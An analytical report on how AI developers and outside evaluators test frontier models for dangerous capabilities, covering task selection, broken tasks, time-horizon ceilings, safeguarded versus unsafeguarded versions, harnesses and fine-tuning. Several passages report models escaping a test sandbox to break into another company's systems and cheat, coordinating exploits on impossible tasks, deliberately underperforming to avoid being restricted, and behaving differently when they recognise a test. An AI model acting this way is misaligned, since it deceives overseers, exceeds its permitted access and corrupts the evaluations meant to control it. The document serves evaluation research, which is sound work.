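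In the laboratory transcripts, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors that novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. A developer that relied on written troubleshooting questions would miss these obstacles and, to that extent, overstate the danger.

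The trial also shows that experts can easily misjudge which step is hardest. The researchers had expected most novices to fail at cell culture, because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded, while DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Developers use similar expert judgements about bottlenecks to choose their proxy tasks.

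Hong and colleagues also left out parts of a real attempt. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let people do the tasks separately, all of which made the work easier. But participants had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using models, and they were not allowed to study at home. Someone determined to make a weapon would face none of those limits. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

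SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled risk, with question sets below them. That ranking seems right, but a developer can't run an eight-week trial before every release. Developers therefore rely mostly on question sets, and can use occasional laboratory trials to check how far to trust them.

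### Cyber: exploitation and everything around it

Cyber tests often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. But besides finding and exploiting a flaw, an attacker has to research the target, deliver malicious code, keep control of the machines and avoid being noticed.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared existing tests with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They used records from Google's own threat analysts. They concluded that testers paid a lot of attention to exploitation but often overlooked how attackers research targets, evade security tools and keep access after breaking in (persistence). Models showed significant potential in these neglected areas.

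They thought the main risk was that AI would make attacks less work. A set of difficult break-ins is a poor way to detect that, because a model could fail every one and still let a criminal research a thousand companies in the time ten used to take.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. Cyber tests have since become longer and more realistic. One example is AISI's imitation company network.

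Taking away tools can also make a test less realistic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in tests of whether a model can discover new security flaws. If the flaw appears in the model's training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. If it doesn't, a model with internet access may look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents that, but real attackers are online, so the test may understate what they could do with the model.

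Developers still have a strong reason to cut off a model's internet access during tests. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS argues that after such failures, testers should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly. A developer could partly make up for the missing access by giving the model offline copies of the tools and documentation an attacker would use, and should report what it withheld.

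Cyber tests can also overstate danger, most obviously when nobody is defending the target. Gekker and colleagues point out that malicious code will probably do no damage on a monitored network if basic security software would catch it. A model that succeeds against an undefended practice system may have shown only that it can write code that this software would catch.

Whether an omission matters depends on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs take the example of a software developer who attacks the power plant or water company that employs them. This person already knows the organisation, so a test can reasonably leave out research on the target, but it does need to cover moving between machines inside the network. If the attacker is an outsider, leaving out research on the target could be a serious gap.

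### Tasks that nobody can solve

A task may be impossible because a file is missing, the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects correct work. In the results, it looks the same as a task that was too hard for the model. If 10 of a test's 50 tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 80%, so no model can reach a threshold that the developer has set at 85%.

Even a few broken tasks matter when testers want to know whether a model is highly reliable. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that if broken tasks limited every score to 98%, METR would estimate every model's time horizon at 99% reliability as zero.

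The best evidence that a task is possible is that someone has done it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which checks the task and shows how long it takes. But it lacked such results for most of its longer tasks, and where nobody had succeeded it used an estimated time. So the check was weakest for the hardest tasks, where a model's failure matters most to a rule-out claim. METR does look for faults. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that it removed some flawed tasks when it updated its suite early in 2026.

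Models given impossible tasks can show abilities that their scores don't measure. CSIS cites a timeline of events before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the timeline, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some tasks that couldn't be solved, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, though nobody had told them to hack anything. A model that behaved this way in a capability test would presumably score zero on the assigned task while showing considerable skill at hacking.

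### Running out of hard tasks

A test also needs tasks that the model fails. METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks that take humans a known amount of time and fitting a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model solves nearly every task, the data contain little evidence of where that point is.

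METR's suite reached this point in 2026. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The estimates had already been getting less precise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in May, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

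Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that solved all five might have a true success rate of anywhere from about 55% to 100% on tasks of that length, because even at 55% it would have a one-in-twenty chance of solving all of them. Running each task several times, as METR does, helps less than one might expect. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated runs mostly gave the same result.

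Two models at a test suite's ceiling can get similar scores even if one could handle much longer work. METR said its suite could still identify a model far more capable than the best public ones, so the ceiling would mainly hide moderate improvements. These improvements can add up from one model to the next.

The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier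 than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR published an update with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week. The longer tasks raise the limit of what the test can measure, but models are still getting closer to that limit. The post presenting the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measuring such abilities is also becoming more difficult.

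The update also includes more open-ended work, where models did worse. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The earlier suite was mainly self-contained software tasks with clear goals and automatic grading, and METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. A developer that used only such tasks could overstate how close its model is to automating research, while the ceiling hid how good the model had become at programming.

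### Signs of a narrow task set

A reviewer can often spot a narrow selection of tasks from the system card alone. One sign is a lack of published sample tasks. Ho and Berg could criticise LAB-Bench and WMDP because anyone can read the questions. For private tests, they could "do little more than take what the labs say on trust". Developers have reasons to keep tasks private. Some tasks contain hazardous information, and published questions can leak into training data or turn up in a search, as a few of Zhang and colleagues' participants discovered. But a developer can usually publish one harmless example of each type of task, which is enough to show whether the model had to recall a fact or solve a problem.

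A missing human baseline is another sign. o3's 43.8% on the VCT is almost twice the experts' average, but it would look like a failing grade without that comparison. Human results also show that the tasks are possible. For an uplift study, the baseline should include people working without the model. If they do well too, the harm may be easier to cause than expected, but not because of the model.

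The most telling sign of a gap is that the developer never connects its tasks to a threat. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and for realistic tests with clear controls. CSIS lists what a test should specify, including the harmful outcome, the attacker and their existing resources, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. With that information, a reviewer can write down the steps of the attack and see which ones have a task. If a step has none, the developer should be able to explain why, for instance because the attacker could already do it. A reviewer should also check how many of the hardest tasks the model failed, and whether any person has completed them.

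## Choosing which version of the model to test, and when

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters. In Anthropic's tests of exploit development, Mythos 5 did far better than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8 to answer.

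Someone who tested only Fable 5 could have concluded that Anthropic's newest model was hardly better at hacking than the one before. That fairly describes what ordinary customers got. But a claim that rules out a dangerous capability must also cover people who get past the filters or steal the weights, and the partners who have Mythos 5, so it should be based on the higher score.

### Checkpoints, refusals and tools

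An early checkpoint usually scores lower than the finished model because it lacks the later training. Two public versions with the same name can also score differently, as the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer that used the June result for the October version would have understated the October version's score by a fifth. Outside evaluators often have to start before the model is finished, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

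In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that all results come from the final checkpoints unless it specifies otherwise, so readers only have to look for the exceptions. Anthropic also states that it notes throughout which of the two products it tested.

Refusal training lowers a model's score when the grader marks refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that test reports state whether refusals were part of the results and how many samples they compromised. Testing a variant that doesn't refuse avoids the problem, but the variant may be weaker for other reasons, as Anthropic suspected with Mythos 5.1.

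The released product may also have tools that the tested version lacked. UK AISI lists changes after release that should prompt new tests, including web search, links to other software, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and services that let customers train the model further. If a developer adds these features only after testing, it has tested a less capable system than the one it sells.

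### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Developers could clear up much of this ambiguity by publishing two sets of results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test each model before adding safeguards and again afterwards. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, trained them away or stole the weights. The second shows whether the safeguards work.

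Testing a model without its safeguards and testing it with them can't replace each other. If a developer tests only the version without safeguards, the model may seem safe only because it isn't very capable, and the developer may then rely on the same untested safeguards for a stronger model. If the developer tests only the safeguarded version, a low score may reflect good safeguards or a weak model, and nobody knows how serious a failure of the safeguards would be.

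Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with WMDP questions too harmless to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two models would look equally dangerous. Judged on compliance alone, o1 would look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with less than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% on the questions. The researchers chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily and called the exercise a proof of concept, and WMDP is a weak measure of real danger for the reasons Ho and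 Berg gave. Still, the comparison shows that a company that publishes only one of the two results can hide large differences between models.

At that time, most companies published results either with or without safeguards, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, the choice most likely to make a model look less capable than it is. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

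Bowen and colleagues would prefer that companies publish the raw scores, but ask them at least to disclose whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance. Even this minimum disclosure is useful only if the company also names the version it tested.

### What the filters did to Fable 5's scores

Outside testers had trouble separating Fable 5's own performance from the effects of its safety filters. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, those effects depended on how testers accessed the model. Through Anthropic's programming interface, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically. Claude Code, one of these apps, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a tester who didn't check the log could credit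 Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published Fable 5's scores under two ways of handling refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

Neither figure measures how many of the questions Fable 5 could answer correctly. If both come from the same run, Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference. In that case, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions and answered at least 89% of the rest correctly (55.56 divided by 62.38). The results don't show how it would have done on the questions it refused.

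The filters hardly changed Fable 5's overall score on Vals AI's index, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. But Vals reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A developer or tester could truthfully say that the filters barely changed the average, even though they determined the results in the fields where dangerous capabilities are most likely.

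The filters also changed over time. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with a new cyber filter that, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Two people who tested Fable 5 a few weeks apart could therefore get quite different biology scores, so any score measured with safeguards on needs a test date.

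### The hidden safeguard on AI development

When Fable 5's filters detected cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train another), the user was told that a weaker model would answer. Requests about frontier AI development were at first handled differently. According to the original system card passage, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, with no sign to the user, by methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an online essay, notes that Anthropic's launch announcement described the visible filters but not this safeguard.

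Anthropic's reason was that it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It described the targets as narrow, such as the design of AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

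That is very little of what customers do. But automating AI research is one of the dangerous capabilities outsiders want to test for, and the affected requests might make up most of such a test. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that if Fable 5 wrote poor training code, outside evaluators could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the safeguard could lower the score every time.

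Most of the critics Goldman quotes had other objections. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science".

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. The company apologised, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to the system card's changelog for June 11, these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic also rewrote the card's main description of the safeguard, so the original policy now appears mostly in the changelog and in a discussion of the model's welfare.

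The hidden safeguard probably didn't affect Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research, because the company and METR both assessed Mythos 5. It affected people who wanted to check that verdict with the public model, Fable 5. They can now see when the filter activates, which resolves Kapoor's objection, but they still can't measure what Fable 5 would have done without it.

### Testing only at the end

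Most outside tests have taken place shortly before a model's public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, with access to code, computing power and internal systems that the public will never have. If the model can automate AI research or break into computer systems, the danger begins when staff start using it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). Some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a model starts running copies of itself without permission or tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And models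 may recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models. Apollo says this happened long before the final checkpoint, so no test of the finished model could have prevented it. The example supports Apollo's case, though Apollo has an interest in making it. Apollo wants evaluators like itself to work inside AI companies, and it agreed to a four-month pilot with OpenAI in November.

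The argument applies less to misuse by the public. A novice who wants help with a virus can't use the model before release unless someone steals it. A test in the final weeks can therefore still be in time, if the developer is willing to delay the launch over a bad result.

Testing earlier has a drawback too, because a checkpoint from the middle of training will probably be weaker than the finished model. A developer therefore can't rely on a single early test. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Triggers would include a model in training beating the previous best on general benchmarks, major changes to the product, and outside research that lets users get more out of an existing model. Such research could make a rule-out claim false even if the developer changes nothing.

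Anthropic took a step in this direction with Claude Mythos Preview, keeping it out of the company's agentic tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen lightweight checks. A day is enough to catch an obvious problem, but not to run a study like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which took eight weeks.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if a developer tests the right version at the right time, the model may sandbag. To do so, it has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly and act on that reason.

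Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag when high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a third task.

Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In comparison runs it found such signs in 0%. This complicates the result, because a model that suspects a test for sandbagging has an obvious reason not to sandbag. The other 48% of samples are more reassuring because the model showed no clear suspicion and still got almost everything right, though it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

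Apollo's results for Meta's Muse Spark were more worrying. The model's reasoning mentioned Apollo and METR by name and called some scenarios classic traps, and the model deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. We therefore can't assume that GPT-5.5's good result holds for other models.

Both findings depended on reasoning that people can read. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't produce it.

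Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts from an automated test of behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It may have recognised the test in more than 43% of transcripts, because those where recognition made no difference should score below 6.

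cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, credits the company for measuring this but objects that it offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% figure shows neither whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, nor by how much. Without that, readers can't work out how far to discount Anthropic's conclusions. The criticism seems fair, particularly since Anthropic had included an experiment on suppressing such awareness in its June card for Mythos 5.

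Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, with mixed results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which awareness of being tested made models look safer than they were. The models did more covert harm when researchers removed that awareness and less when researchers added it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

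In an outside experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. The experiment was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

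These experiments mostly concern how models behave, and their results may not carry over to tests of what models can do. The 43% figure does not mean that 43% of Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low. Recognising a test can even raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

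A developer could get more direct evidence by running its dangerous-capability tests twice, once normally and once with the model's awareness suppressed, and publishing both scores. A higher score in the second run would suggest that the first run understated the capability. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because interfering with a model's internal activity may also make it worse at the task.

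## Drawing out what the model can do: prompts, tools, harness and further training

After choosing which version of its model to test, a developer has to decide how hard to try to make it succeed. It can reword the prompt, give the model tools, build a better harness, pick the best of several outputs or train the model further. Each method generally takes more resources than the one before and is available to fewer attackers. If the model fails a test, that is little evidence of what it could do for attackers who try harder than the tester did, so the developer has to match its effort to theirs.

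### Five levels of effort

Prompting takes very few resources, and anyone with an account can do it. Testers can ask the model to plan, to split the task into parts or to check its answer. They can also supply general facts that it lacks, such as today's date or how its tools work. Without this help, models can fail in ways that reveal little about their ability. METR's examples include waiting for confirmation that nobody will give and explaining how to do a task instead of doing it.

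Tools let a model act, usually through a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. An attacker can get most of these ready-made in commercial coding agents. Tools can also inflate a score. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of coding agents, the models could browse the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

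The harness controls what the model sees at each step and what happens to its output. It matters most on long tasks, because once the record of a task no longer fits in the model's context window, the harness has to delete or summarise the older material, which developers call compaction. Building a good harness takes time and skill. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for just two of the models in its time-horizon paper. But attackers can now get a model to do some of the programming. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build a custom attack harness.

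A tester can also generate several outputs and keep the best. This multiplies the computing required, and an attacker who does it needs some way to recognise a good output. That is easy with a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, but a novice comparing eight protocols for growing a virus may not know which to trust.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the task, requires either its weights or a service through which the developer lets customers train it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with the skill and money can do this. Otherwise, it is limited to insiders, people who steal the weights, and approved customers.

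Research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* found that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. But experiments that changed only the elicitation have shown that the gain varies enormously from case to case.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing servers, building simple websites and answering research questions. The base version, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of them in a simple harness with a command line and Python. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had received further training, succeeded on 30% in the same harness. The gain was 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

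METR then kept the June version and improved the tools and harness around it. METR switched to OpenAI's message format and added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, to pick one. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

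METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Some of the 26 points may reflect poor prompting, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base version. But METR couldn't train the full weights, and few of its tasks resembled dangerous work. OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 much less on hacking than on ordinary requests, so its hacking may have had more room to improve.

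The experiment also showed how easily a tester can lower a score by accident. With the same model, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, two popular open-source harnesses at the time, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness.

### A harness that forgets

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as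 much text.

OpenAI benefits from a higher score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The second harness also cost less at every setting.

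OpenAI found the same kind of effect in a dangerous capability, hacking. GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness uses compaction. An attack can take hundreds of steps, and a model that loses a password it found on the first machine may never get into the fifth. Without compaction, the test would have understated how well the model can hack.

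OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 result because the low score puzzled it. A developer has less reason to be puzzled by a low score on a dangerous-capability test, since that is the result it wants.

### When the choice of harness matters

Starace compared three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. A second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. A third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions varied by only 6 points.

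The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software error. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different browsing tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses shared a set of tools and raised Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, but a serious attacker would probably turn them on.

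In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models under more than one harness. The choice of harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. In the most extreme cases, one harness cost about 100 times as much as another for the same accuracy. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 100 times as many attempts with the cheaper harness, which matters for misuse even if the top score stays the same. Changing the harness on the GAIA benchmark helped some models and hurt others.

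Most of these comparisons are between a specialised harness and one particular general-purpose harness, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. That harness could be unsuited to some work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a set of software tasks from the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a harness built for software and 34% with the general-purpose one.

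Two other studies found little difference between harnesses. In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, gave longer time horizons than its own default harnesses. It resampled its tasks many times and counted how often each product gave a longer time horizon than the default. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5% with GPT-5.

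METR thinks this is partly because people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan and submitted a poor solution when it should have started again. METR quadrupled Opus's token budget in case the limit was holding Claude Code back, but the time horizon barely changed. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, but doubted that using it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling could matter if a developer is claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

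Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They also reran the same model in the same harness with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a median of 13% of tasks had a different outcome when the harness changed, and the median was the same for reruns with nothing changed. On a larger set of easier tasks, eight of the twelve differences they measured were within 5 points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

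They did find exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, though the size of the lead is uncertain with so few tasks. They also cite an earlier study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

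These results are easier to reconcile if harnesses differ mainly in how much they hinder the model. A capable model with a working command line and enough memory for the task does about equally well in most good harnesses. Its score can collapse if the harness deletes its reasoning, cuts off its answers or makes it work through an unsuitable interface. Memory makes a great difference, but only on tasks that don't fit comfortably in the context window. A developer therefore gains little by switching between good harnesses, but has to make sure that its own doesn't hinder the model.

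### Do stronger models need less help?

Some evidence from coding tests suggests that harnesses matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software repairs depending on the harness, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that complex harnesses add less to stronger models on SWE-bench Verified.

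But the narrowing may come partly from the tasks. When a model already solves three quarters of them, a better harness has less room to help. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, and the three Claude models fit this prediction on GAIA's easier questions. With the error-affected runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for the small Haiku model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so they did not narrow as the models got stronger. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at ARC-AGI-3, and it still gained about 36 points from a harness with better memory.

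A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on the tasks the model fails. Those tasks are by definition hard for it, so a developer can't assume that its newest model needs less elicitation on them.

### Why a fair comparison can understate a model

Testers often use the same harness for every model so that differences in scores reflect the models. METR uses a small set of shared harnesses to measure time horizons for this reason, and ARC Prize gives the same reason for its standard harness. But a shared harness leaves out features that only some models use, so scores can be too low even when the comparison is fair.

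OpenAI advises outside evaluators who want to compare models to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and to choose a harness or set of harnesses in advance. To measure what a model can do, it advises them to use the strongest credible setup, including the harness and budget that a capable user would choose, and to explain why it is credible. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs this second kind of test. If it publishes scores from a shared harness instead, readers can compare its models with one another but can't tell how close any of them is to the threshold.

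ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best score when measuring a model's maximum capability. That can be expensive, but Starace points out that running even one alternative would show whether a score depends heavily on the harness.

OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. For a June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up Codex. This baseline guards against a broken or badly outdated harness, but METR's result with GPT-5 suggests that it won't always produce the highest score.

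### Fine-tuning as a check

If a model stays below a threshold even with prompts, tools and harnesses, the developer can train it on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone could then retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the imagined attacker as technically expert, able to collect training data on harmful tasks and willing to spend millions of dollars on computing.

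They first trained the larger model to stop refusing, without making it less capable. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it better at biology (with a web browser) and hacking (with a command line and a browser).

In biology the scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the browser and the removal of refusals. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with training data aimed at that problem.

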